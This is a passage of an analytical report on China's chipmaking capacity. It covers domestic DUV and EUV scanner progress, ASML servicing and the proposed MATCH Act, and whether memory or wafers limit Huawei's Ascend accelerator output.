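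A shortage of parts may limit production in 2027. Some critical parts still come from Japan, so a future export rule could cut them off. The delays that have held back production in 2026, though, have been at local suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. Those suppliers couldn't keep up with production of five machines, and Aishengna would need four times as many parts from them to build 20 in 2027.

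Nobody outside the project knows how fast or how accurate the machine is. Tom's Hardware compares it with an ASML scanner that processes 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5nm, but that overlay is too loose a benchmark for advanced chips, and the NXT:2100i's 1.3nm is a better one. Whether the machine can make 7nm-class chips depends on overlay, so a resolution of 28nm in a single exposure is little evidence either way.

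SMEE's history is a reason for caution. The company was founded in 2002, when a state programme assigned it to build a DUV scanner. It earned about $50 million from a less advanced type of machine in the early 2010s, then withdrew it for lack of interest. Its SSA600, a dry scanner for 90nm chips, has existed as a prototype since 2011. Tom's Hardware lists it as in mass production by May 2025, but AI Futures Project finds negligible sales. In 2023 one of SMEE's shareholders announced a 28nm immersion scanner, the SSA800, and quickly deleted the post. No fab is known to have used one. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a scanner with an overlay of 15 nanometres, which is several times too coarse for 7nm-class layers.

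DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports SMEE's more recent claims that it gets more than 90% of the key components for its chipmaking scanners inside China and that the machines are advancing into volume production. A high share of local parts makes the scanners less vulnerable to sanctions but doesn't show how well they work.

### When a Chinese scanner could make 7nm-class chips

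UBS and AI Futures Project forecast different milestones for Chinese immersion scanners, so their dates don't necessarily conflict. UBS expects immersion scanners in general to reach high-volume production within two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project puts commercial use, meaning large-scale production of 7nm chips on Chinese machines, in the mid-2030s.

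AI Futures Project bases its date on ASML's history. It judges Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be about level with ASML's 2007 machines. ASML shipped the NXT:1980Di in 2015, and TSMC began commercial 7nm production with immersion scanners in 2018. At the same pace, China would ship a comparable scanner in 2033 and begin commercial 7nm production with its own scanners in 2036. Comparing how the two industries progressed from their first DUV efforts to 7nm production gives a range of 2032 to 2038.

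AI Futures Project acknowledges that one company's history is a weak basis for a forecast. Chinese firms know which designs worked for ASML, can take its machines apart and have hired some of its former staff. The state pays for development that a commercial supplier might abandon. AI systems could also speed up the software and simulation work, though AI Futures Project calls the size of that effect a large source of uncertainty. But Chinese makers of optics and other components have less experience than the firms ASML relied on. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030.

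Chinese academics and industry executives have proposed a more modest goal for a similar date. They suggested that the five-year plan running to 2030 aim for stable production at 14nm with Chinese equipment and only trial operation of a fully domestic 7nm line. Because even people who want rapid progress set this goal, a projection for 2029 or 2030 shouldn't assume that Chinese scanners print the critical layers of Ascend chips in volume.

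They could still help by taking over easier work. If each machine completed half as many passes a month as an ASML scanner, counting both speed and downtime, twenty of them would match the output of ten ASML machines. That would add about 43,000 wafers a month at 34 passes per wafer, or 36,500 on N+3 at 40 passes. The gain would be the same if they printed only coarse layers or 28nm chips, freeing ASML machines for the critical layers, provided the freed machines were accurate enough.

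This is a large addition to SMIC's advanced capacity but only 3% of the national fleet. By the estimate above, China bought 26 ASML scanners in 2026, which provide more than twice as much scanner time as Aishengna's planned output for 2027. If Aishengna built five machines in 2026 and 20 in each of the next three years, those 65 machines would equal about 32 ASML machines by the end of 2029. They could print around 105,000 N+4 wafers a month at 45 passes each, assuming other equipment didn't run short.

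This capacity counts only after fabs qualify the machines by showing that they can print saleable wafers day after day. JP Morgan analysts quoted by Reuters say that what matters is yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. A Chinese scanner at SMIC also has to align its patterns with those from the ASML machines beside it, since most wafers would go through both.

The clearest sign of success would be a repeat order from a fab that could still buy from ASML. Orders alone are weaker evidence than they used to be, because Chinese fabs have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers since the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers with published throughput and yield, and for deliveries close to the planned 20 in 2027. AI Futures Project would give more weight to SMIC installing many of the machines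 in its production lines than to any announcement by SMEE. It would also help to know which layers the machines print, because printing the cut masks of M0 is a much harder test of a scanner than printing M6.

### Why losing service would hurt sooner than losing sales

A ban on new scanners might take years to affect China's output of advanced wafers, because the existing scanners would keep running. At the 2026 rate, the ban would deprive China of about 26 machines a year, or 8% of the fleet, and SMIC already owns equipment it hasn't been able to put to use.

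Losing ASML's service would affect every scanner at once. According to Huxiu, the machines need regular calibration, replacement parts for the light source, lens and wafer stage, and software updates for process changes. Chinese engineers handle routine maintenance, but the fabs still depend on ASML to calibrate core modules and diagnose complex faults. If poorer maintenance cut productive hours by 10% across 343 machines, China would lose the equivalent of 34 scanners' output, which is more scanners than it buys in a year.

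Losing service could lower yield as well as the number of wafers, because overlay could deteriorate before the scanners stop. A drift of half a nanometre might not matter to a 28nm chip, but it could ruin many dies on N+3.

How quickly this would happen is uncertain. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that other technicians would soon take over the repairs and that China would never again depend on ASML for them. He has a commercial interest in this argument because service and upgrades brought ASML €3.3 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 28% of its revenue. But Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have already spent two years extending the life of their scanners with third-party engineers and grey-market parts.

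The size of the fleet also gives China some protection. SMIC needs only about 16 scanners to make 60,000 N+3 wafers a month, so it could reserve its best machines, engineers and spare parts for those lines and accept lower output of older products. It could also take parts from other scanners. Moving a scanner between fabs would be harder, because it has to be reinstalled and recalibrated, and the proposed US law counts both as servicing. Output of advanced chips would therefore probably fall less than output of mature ones, though advanced chips would be more sensitive to any loss of accuracy.

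### The MATCH Act and the allied rules

The MATCH Act's wording on servicing has softened, although news reports often describe the bill as a servicing ban. The bill calls for allied countries to adopt controls that match its own. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) draft of 27 March, servicing at covered Chinese fabs would need a licence, and governments would refuse it as a matter of policy. The committee text of 22 April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) kept a presumption of denial for equipment exports to key fabs but dropped it for servicing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) similarly reports that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines under the version being negotiated in December. Washington could still refuse every request, so the effect would depend on how officials used the power.

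The bill had not become law as of 8 December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. But Senator Ruben Gallego said the proposal was too broad and might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

If it passes, the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to bring their rules into line. If it were signed at the end of December 2026, they would have until late May 2027. The United States could then use its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over foreign-made machines that rely on American technology. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* points out that the act would also move these controls from agency rules into statute. That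 would make them harder for a later administration to trade away.

*Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, warned parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. He planned to lobby against the bill in Washington on 9 and 10 December. Current Dutch rules require a licence to export immersion scanners to China, and since September 2024 they have covered the NXT:1970i and 1980i as well as newer models. These rules don't ban exports outright, and the Netherlands has no general prohibition on servicing at Chinese fabs.

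Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Its scanner exports matter little here, because Nikon has only about 1% of the immersion market. Japan has more influence through the other machines on a production line and the parts that Aishengna still imports. Patel and colleagues found that both allies often follow new US controls about six months late, or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. They would probably use the 150 days to stockpile spare parts as well as machines.

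### Wafer capacity in 2029 and 2030

SemiAnalysis forecasts that capacity will grow by 20,000 wafers a month in 2027, the last year of its forecast, to reach 80,000. If that pace continues, capacity will reach 120,000 at the end of 2029, the midpoint of 2029–2030. This is a reasonable central assumption. It leaves out Huawei's own fabs, but SemiAnalysis's starting figure may be too high, since Nikkei Asia gives a lower one for current output.

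The low case of 60,000 allows for a lasting shortage of other equipment or a serious loss of servicing. The high case of 300,000 is half the total the national goal for 2030 implies and would require large contributions from Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked fabs. All three figures cover phone processors and other 7nm-class chips as well as AI accelerators.

On N+4, the central case needs about 37 scanners as productive as ASML's, or 11% of the estimated fleet, and the high case needs about 92, or 27%. China could reach either without new scanners if it moved enough of its machines to advanced lines, kept them accurate and obtained the rest of the equipment. Because those conditions are uncertain, wafer capacity is the largest source of uncertainty in logic-limited output, varying by a factor of five between the low and high cases, compared with about 2.2 for yield and 1.44 for density.

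## When Chinese EUV machines could make chips in volume

The estimates of density, yield and wafer output so far assume that SMIC keeps using DUV. EUV scanners could improve all three, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has had a prototype since early 2025. But making EUV light is only the first of several steps, and it took 13 years to get from ASML's first prototypes to commercial chips.

### The parts of an EUV scanner

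Glass and air absorb EUV light, so ASML had to redesign almost the whole machine. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists the main parts as the light source, the optical column, the mask (also called a reticle), the vacuum chamber, and the handler and stage that move the wafer.

The latest commercial source vaporises 60,000 droplets of tin a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. A curved mirror called the collector gathers the EUV light and focuses it into the scanner. Tin debris gradually reduces how much light the collector reflects, so the collector has to be kept clean even if the source is bright.

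The other optics are also mirrors, each with more than 100 thin layers. Even a good one absorbs about 30% of the light, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections. The mirrors also have to be so smooth that if one were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be no bigger than a toy car, according to Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. Below the optics, the stage positions the wafer in a vacuum to within a nanometre. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that the stage in ASML's newest machine checks and corrects itself 20,000 times a second.

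A fab also needs masks, resist and inspection tools made for EUV. The mask is a layered mirror with the circuit pattern in an absorbing film on top. Ordinary light can miss a flaw buried in the layers, so mask makers need inspection machines that use EUV light. Each EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. If too few land on one spot of the resist, a contact hole may fail to open.

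### The Shenzhen prototype

Most public knowledge of China's effort comes from Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025 and was testing it. The machine generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The team failed to match the size of ASML's machines, then made the prototype many times larger to improve its power, and it now fills nearly an entire factory floor.

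Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines, which the sources said would have been nearly impossible without them. The project salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediaries to hide the buyer. The prototype also contains export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved.

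The prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers have struggled to obtain optics like those of Zeiss. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics made the prototype operational by bringing EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

The government's goal is to produce working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Some later articles, including The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), describe the goal as beginning mass production by 2028. That is a much larger claim, because a prototype can make a working chip long before anyone can run it profitably in a fab.

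Little has come out since. Tom's Hardware wrote in August 2026 that the prototype hadn't yet exposed a wafer, a stronger claim than Reuters' statement that it had made no working chips. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, spoke to foreign reporters on 29 September, and Huawei published a summary in October. Yu called EUV machines key to making advanced chips and said that China was developing them but still relied on DUV (IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026)). He presented LogicFolding as a way to improve chips while access to some technology is restricted. His remarks are consistent with Reuters' report, but he gave no date. Chinese media claimed in March 2025 that Huawei would begin EUV trial production that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed it.

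The evidence is uneven across the parts a fab would need:

| Part | Public evidence in China | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Several working prototypes, with some published figures | Good for making light, weak for production power |
| Mirrors | Good enough to make the Shenzhen prototype operational | Weak |
| Vacuum stages | Second-hand and reverse-engineered parts, with no published accuracy | Weak |
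| Masks and inspection | Reuters' report covers neither | Very weak |
| Resist | Research has barely begun, according to AI Futures Project | Very weak |

AI Futures Project adds that Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the resist even for older kinds of DUV lithography. A Chinese scanner that depended on Japanese resist would still be vulnerable to export controls.

The low rating for mirrors is based partly on evidence from China's DUV machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the country's flagship DUV scanner uses Zeiss lenses sold only to ASML. DUV lenses and EUV mirrors are different products, but if Chinese suppliers couldn't provide the lenses, they are unlikely to be close to matching Zeiss's EUV mirrors.

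### Chinese light sources compared with ASML's

Three Chinese groups have reported results for EUV light sources. Lin Nan leads the best-known academic team. Reuters calls him ASML's former head of light source technology, while Asia Times describes him as a scientist at ASML's research division from 2015 to 2021. He then joined the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, where his team filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. He moved to Beihang University in October 2025. Asia Times found no public evidence linking him to the Shenzhen project, so his results may not describe the prototype's source.

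In a March 2025 paper, Lin's team reported converting 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. A Dutch research centre had reached 3.2% in a similar experiment in 2019. According to Asia Times, commercial sources need about 5.5%, and the team thinks its method could reach 6%. The team uses a solid-state laser instead of a carbon dioxide laser like ASML's, which lets it draw on China's strong laser industry and avoid some patents.

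The amount of light a source produces depends on the laser's average power as well as the conversion efficiency. The team's laser fires pulses of up to 600 millijoules. Firing 50,000 pulses of that energy a second would require an average power of 30 kilowatts. Asia Times compares the actual laser to those used for removing tattoos.

Chinese media report that Zhao Yongpeng's team at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different design, which passes an electric discharge through tin vapour.

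The third group is Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 with roots in Tsinghua University (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). It showed a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai in October 2026. Its product page lists an output above 15 watts, a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation (EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*), but it is unclear whether the model on display had those specifications. Staff said that 90% of the system was domestic and that mass production could be three to five years away, or between 2029 and 2031. This estimate covers only the light source, which someone would still have to build into a scanner.

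| Source | EUV power | Conversion efficiency | Continuous running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin Nan's team, 2025 | Not reported | 3.42% | Not reported |
| Harbin, 2025 | About 100 W | Not reported | Not reported |
| Langdao, 2026 | Over 15 W | At least 1.5% (inferred) | Over 100 hours |
| ASML, first NXE machine, 2010 | 1 W | Not reported | Not reported |
| ASML, production, 2018 | 250 W | About 5.5% | Enough for volume production |
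| ASML, production, 2026 | About 600 W | About 5.5% or higher | Around the clock, with planned maintenance |

Langdao's efficiency is 15 watts of light divided by 1,000 watts of laser power. The true figure could be much higher, because Langdao doesn't state where it measured the light. ASML's figures are for the light that enters the scanner. If Langdao measured at the plasma, much of its 15 watts would not reach the scanner. A 100-hour run lasts only about four days, whereas a production source has to work for months with short, predictable stops. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

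Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes two Korean professors who see publicity motives behind such announcements, including persuading the United States and its allies that export controls are futile and attracting funding. Langdao's figures may still be accurate, but these motives are a reason to give more weight to evidence from fabs.

### From watts to wafers

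Source power matters because each wafer needs a certain dose of light. A weaker source takes longer to deliver it:

**time per wafer = fixed time + light energy per wafer ÷ source power**

The fixed time covers moving and swapping wafers. Two of ASML's machines allow a rough estimate of both constants. A 250-watt source gave 125 wafers an hour, or 28.8 seconds each. According to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026), a 600-watt source gives about 220 an hour, or 16.4 seconds each. Putting both results into the formula gives a fixed time of 7.5 seconds and about 5,330 joules of source light per wafer.

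| Source power | Wafers per hour | Comparable source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 W | 0.7 | ASML, 2010 |
| 15 W | 10 | Langdao, if measured as ASML does |
| 100 W | 59 | Harbin, on the same condition |
| 250 W | 125 | ASML, 2018 |
| 600 W | 220 | ASML, 2026 |
| 1,000 W | 281 | ASML, planned for 2030 |

This assumes both machines use the same dose and have equally good optics. The bottom row shows the limits of that assumption, since ASML expects 330 wafers an hour at 1,000 watts. At low power the fixed time hardly matters, so throughput is nearly proportional to power. If only a quarter of Langdao's 15 watts reached the scanner, output would fall to about 2.5 wafers an hour.

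An early Chinese machine could do worse than the table suggests. An ASML presentation published by EUV Litho puts its 2006 prototype at 4 wafers an hour with about 8 watts, although it used only a third to a half of the dose that ASML planned for later machines. In the same presentation, ASML planned more than 100 watts for the machine due in 2010, but that machine started with 1 watt. Even ASML, which eventually succeeded, could not forecast source power reliably.

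### Alternatives to ASML's design

Harbin's discharge source is simpler than ASML's but harder to scale to high power. According to Asia Times, manufacturers usually use such sources to inspect masks and test resist. A 100-watt version could therefore help fill a gap in China's supply chain even if it never powers a production scanner.

A particle accelerator could supply far more light. Researchers at Tsinghua University propose steady-state microbunching, in which electrons circulate in tight bunches and emit EUV light together. The ring would be 100 to 150 metres around and might feed several scanners. The project has reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, considers synchrotrons, a related type of accelerator, impractical for manufacturing. The US start-up xLight is developing an accelerator source for ASML's scanners.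 An accelerator would replace only the light source, so China would still need the mirrors, masks, stages and resist.

Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned template into the resist instead of projecting the pattern with EUV light. Canon sells a nanoimprint machine. The template is harder to make than a scanner's mask because its pattern must be the same size as the final one, while the mask's is four times larger. Contact also wears the template and can trap particles, and any damage repeats on every die. Nanoimprint suits memory better than logic because memory makers can build in spare cells to replace faulty ones. It is therefore an unlikely route to large AI dies by 2030.

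### Five milestones and ASML's record

EUV light, working chips and mass production are separate achievements, though news reports often treat them as nearly the same. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) gives ASML's own chronology, in which they came years apart. ASML started its EUV programme in 1997 and assigned a small team to build a prototype in 2001. It shipped the first two prototypes in 2006, to imec in Belgium and a university laboratory in Albany, New York. In 2008 the Albany machine produced the first EUV test chips that covered a scanner's full exposure area. A pre-production model followed in 2010 and the first production model in 2013, but the light source reached 250 watts only in 2018. Samsung released the first phones with EUV-made chips in 2019, and ASML shipped its 100th EUV machine in December 2020.

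Reuters, followed by Heise, dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001. According to Hofman, ASML only started building it that year. The difference matters for a forecast because ASML took 18 years to reach a commercial product counting from 2001, but only 13 counting from 2006.

The table uses the later date and counts forward from the Shenzhen prototype's completion in early 2025.

| Milestone | ASML | China at ASML's pace | At 1.5 times the pace | At twice the pace |
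|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine makes EUV light | 2006 | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
| It exposes a wafer | 2006 | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
| It makes a working chip | 2008 | 2027 | 2026 | 2026 |
| A fab qualifies it for products | 2019 | 2038 | 2034 | 2031–2032 |
| Fabs have a large fleet | 2020 | 2039 | 2034 | 2032 |

ASML's machines probably made light and exposed wafers before they shipped in 2006, so the intervals are rough. The wait between those two steps was short for the 2010 model. Semiconductor Digest's *ASML’s pre-production EUV tool achieves first light* reports that ASML expected a customer to have wafers by the end of the same year. If the Shenzhen machine had not exposed a wafer by August 2026, it was already behind ASML's pace on that step. This is weak evidence, because a successful exposure might be kept secret.

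China aims to make a working chip in 2028, a year later than it would at ASML's pace, so the target isn't far-fetched. But ASML took 11 years to get from test chips to commercial products. At that pace, a chip in 2028 would lead to a qualified machine in 2039, or in 2041 if the chip came in 2030.

China may also need much longer than ASML did to get from qualification to a fleet of machines. ASML had spent a decade shipping machines and building up suppliers by the time the first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale. A project that relies on salvaged parts can't build many machines in advance.

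AI Futures Project gets similar dates from the same history. It matches the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's machines of 2006 to 2008, which gives commercial 5nm production with EUV in China between 2037 and 2039. Its second method uses the American timeline, in which 23 years passed between the founding of an industry consortium for EUV in 1997 and TSMC's 5nm production in 2020. If China started in 2015 or 2021 and took as long, it would reach 5nm production in 2038 or 2044.

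UBS analysts place China about where ASML stood in 2004, 15 years before mass production, and expect no viable EUV machine within a decade (The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*). They based this on patents for light sources and lasers, which may understate the progress of a secret project that has good reason not to publish its designs. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic and predicts "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, but AI Futures Project points out that ASML's own machines fitted that description from 2006 to 2019. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks a one-off demonstration is possible but doubts that China will have a machine for volume production within a decade. All of these forecasts are compatible with the Shenzhen prototype producing a working chip by 2030.

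### Whether a follower moves faster

ASML spent much of its EUV development time finding out what would work. It tried xenon before settling on tin, and later discovered that it could get more light by flattening each droplet first. The light source was its worst bottleneck and took eight years to go from 1 watt to 250. As with DUV scanners, Chinese engineers can start from the known solution and learn from former ASML staff. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that a Chinese machine was "technically feasible" and only a question of time.

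Money is also less of a constraint for China than it was for ASML, which invested more than €6 billion in EUV over 17 years and needed Intel, Samsung and TSMC to share the cost. The third phase of China's national chip fund has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). Lithography is a priority, but the fund also has to cover many other technologies.

AI could shorten some of the engineering. ASML uses neural networks to simulate fluid flow in one part of its source and expects them to cut each simulation from 24 hours to seconds, so engineers can try many more designs. Physical tests will still limit much of the work, according to AI Futures Project. But AI's effect could grow quickly before 2030, which is a good reason to treat ASML's pace as a slow case.

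The first argument on the other side concerns optics. Hofman reports that ASML had expected optics to be its hardest problem, but Zeiss solved it early. China has no equivalent of Zeiss, and knowing a mirror's specification isn't enough to be able to polish it. Zeiss and ASML spent 25 years and more than 10 million working hours developing the optics for ASML's newest machines, according to Nikkei Asia. Each set takes a year to make.

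Recruited engineers have only part of the knowledge. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that people who work on the light source often don't know how the optics work. The Shenzhen project may make this worse, because its staff work under false names and Huawei keeps teams isolated from one another. ASML, by contrast, developed its machines openly with customers and suppliers. AI Futures Project reports that a TSMC director described ASML's and TSMC's engineers as "one team".

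SMIC is also a weaker partner than TSMC was, because it has less experience at the frontier and export controls limit the other tools it needs for 5nm-class test wafers. When yields are already low, its engineers may struggle to tell whether a fault comes from the scanner or from another step. A fleet of Chinese EUV machines would also need thousands of new parts from Chinese suppliers. ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, and each of its EUV machines has more than 100,000 components.

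China seems most likely to move quickly on the light source and least likely to on mirrors, resist and the supply chain. A fab needs all of them, so the date depends on whichever takes longest. A reasonable central estimate is that China moves about 1.5 times as fast as ASML did and qualifies a machine around 2034, with a plausible range of 2031 to 2040. To have one in production by the end of 2030, China would have to do in less than six years what took ASML 13. The probability of that is perhaps 5%.

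### What early EUV would change first

SMIC would probably use its first EUV machines to simplify a process it already had, as TSMC did when it introduced EUV on a version of its 7nm process. If that process were N+4, the machines could print the layers that need the most DUV passes. If these were M0, M2, the transistor contacts and the vias between M0 and M3, then by the rough counts in the wafer estimate, 7 EUV passes would replace about 22 of the 45 immersion passes, leaving about 30 passes in all.

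Fewer passes would mean fewer chances for misalignment and contamination. If defect density fell from 0.17 to 0.12 per square centimetre, the yield of a 400-square-millimetre die would rise from 51% to 62%, and each wafer would give about 22% more good dies. The size of the drop in defect density is an assumption, and yield could fall at first while SMIC learned to control faults in EUV masks and resist.

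A machine like ASML's early ones wouldn't be good enough for N+4. According to a presentation published by EUV Litho, ASML's 2010 model printed lines at a pitch of 54 nanometres, with an overlay error of up to 4.5 nanometres. N+4 would need a pitch of about 35 nanometres on its M2 metal layer and an overlay error of around 2 nanometres. The Shenzhen prototype could produce a working test chip, perhaps with one undemanding EUV layer, and still be unable to make Ascend dies.

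Higher density would come later because, although a standard EUV scanner can print a pitch of about 26 nanometres in one exposure, SMIC would need new transistors, design rules and cell libraries to take advantage of that pitch. Hofman notes that ASML's customers needed one or two process generations to learn how to use EUV fully.

Even an early success would have little effect on output in 2030. An EUV machine with a 100-watt source that ran half the time would complete about 22,000 passes a month, enough for 3,100 wafers at 7 passes each. Five such machines could process 15,500 wafers a month, or about 13% of the 120,000 assumed for China's advanced capacity. If those wafers gave 22% more good dies, China's total would rise by about 3%.

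## Turning wafers into accelerators and checking the memory limit

Early EUV machines would add only a few percent to Chinese output in 2030, so projections to that year depend mostly on the wafers SMIC prints with DUV. But in 2026 China could probably print far more logic dies than it could supply with memory.

### From 20,000 wafers a month to 3 million H100-equivalents

Suppose SMIC starts 20,000 wafers a month for AI chips, the most that Patel and colleagues allocate to Ascend in their 2025 baseline. Suppose also that each wafer carries 400-square-millimetre Ascend 950 dies and that 50 of them work, a yield of 35%.

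| Step | Calculation | Result for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 20,000 × 12 | 240,000 |
| Good dies | 240,000 × 50 | 12 million |
| Packages | 12 million ÷ 2 | 6 million |
| Computing power | 6 million × 0.5 | 3 million H100e |

The factor of 0.5 is the ratio of the Ascend 950's peak rate at eight-bit precision, 1 quadrillion operations a second, to the H100's, about 1.98 quadrillion. If a fifth of packages fail in assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, 4.8 million accelerators remain, equivalent to 2.4 million H100e.

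The same arithmetic shows that some published figures are wrong. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month". But a wafer holds only about 80 of the 665-square-millimetre dies that Huawei used in 2025, so 20,000 wafers would produce about 1.6 million even if every die worked. They probably meant per year, as Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports. That article also says Huawei could get over 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026 from half of SMIC's advanced wafers, at a yield below 50%. Getting that many from 30,000 wafers a month would require a 69% yield.

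### Why Huawei makes a quarter as many

Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei in 2026 is 1.5 million units and 0.88 million H100 equivalents. It built this estimate up from the memory available for each chip.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 0.38 million |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.34 million |
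| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.12 million |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.04 million |

The last column splits Epoch AI's total by chip. It implies that a 910C is worth about 0.79 H100e, more than its successor, because the 910C has two-thirds more logic silicon.

Memory accounts for most of the gap between this estimate and the 4.8 million accelerators in the example. Chinese suppliers provide enough HBM for only 240,000 of them. Huawei makes the rest of its chips with foreign HBM, which it can't count on, or with memory that limits what the chips can be used for.

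The estimate also uses fewer wafers than the example. At 50 good dies per wafer and with the same packaging losses, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s need about 4,500 wafers a month. If SMIC also made every logic die for the 910Cs at the same defect density, with none from TSMC, it would need another 6,400 wafers a month. The total would be about 10,900, a little over half of the example's 20,000. SMIC could use the remainder for phone processors or other designers' AI chips.

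Huawei's shipments don't prove that memory is the limit, because poor yield could explain much of the gap without any memory shortage. At a yield of about 8%, the Ascend 950s alone would use all 20,000 wafers.

Production is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JPMorgan estimates that SMIC needs six months to finish a wafer of AI chips, roughly twice as long as TSMC, and that packaging and module assembly take two more months. An accelerator finished in 2026 therefore began as a wafer between May 2025 and April 2026. This eight-month delay wouldn't reduce annual output if wafer starts were constant, but it lowers a year's output by about 17% if they grow by a third each year, and by 37% if they double.

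The effect is larger for memory, because Chinese HBM production is growing faster. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator. It also treats capacity forecasts as year-end figures, not annual averages. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM by three quarters.

Even that may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) cites unnamed analysts who expect large shipments of the 950DT at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. If all 320,000 units slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 0.72 million H100e.

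### Whether memory or wafers are short now

Epoch AI treats HBM as the limit on Huawei's production. Liang and Li stress SMIC's limited 7nm capacity, but they compare it with chip design ability, not with HBM. TMTPost's July 2026 opinion column *华为43%，寒武11%* makes the most detailed case for a wafer shortage. It estimates that SMIC can make 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 against demand for 4.2 million. According to the column, Huawei has a five-year contract for 43% of the capacity.

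The column gives no sources for these numbers, and they are inconsistent. It assigns Huawei 15,000 of 70,000 wafers a month, or 21%. A full year at 70,000 wafers a month would mean only three AI chips per wafer, so either phone chips take most of the wafers or SMIC reaches that capacity only late in the year. Still, 43% of 2.6 million chips is 1.1 million, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the Ascend 950. The two explanations predict similar shipments, so sales figures can't show which is right.

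A change in US rules makes a wafer shortage more likely. Until November 2026, a mainland Chinese company could have a chip made abroad at 16nm or below without a licence if the foundry or an approved packaging firm verified that the chip had no more than 30 billion transistors. Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, reports that a US rule in force since 19 November ended this exemption. New designs that the US government has not already classified must now wait for case-by-case approval or be made at a mainland fab.

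In 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC could give more wafers to AI partly because Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo could still use TSMC. That argument is now weaker, but how much depends on how many licences Washington grants and how many of the returning chips need a 7nm-class process, since SMIC can make 14nm chips on other lines. In *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*, Pan and Baptista (2026) report the company's own forecast, but the tightness could just as easily come from a shortage of memory as of wafers.

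The evidence for a memory shortage is more direct. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Huawei has asked some customers for its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, to find their own HBM. Huawei would have little reason to do this if it were short of logic dies. A broker in Shenzhen put the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, but China's requests in the 2025 trade talks support it. Patel and colleagues note that China asked Washington to relax controls on HBM and did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

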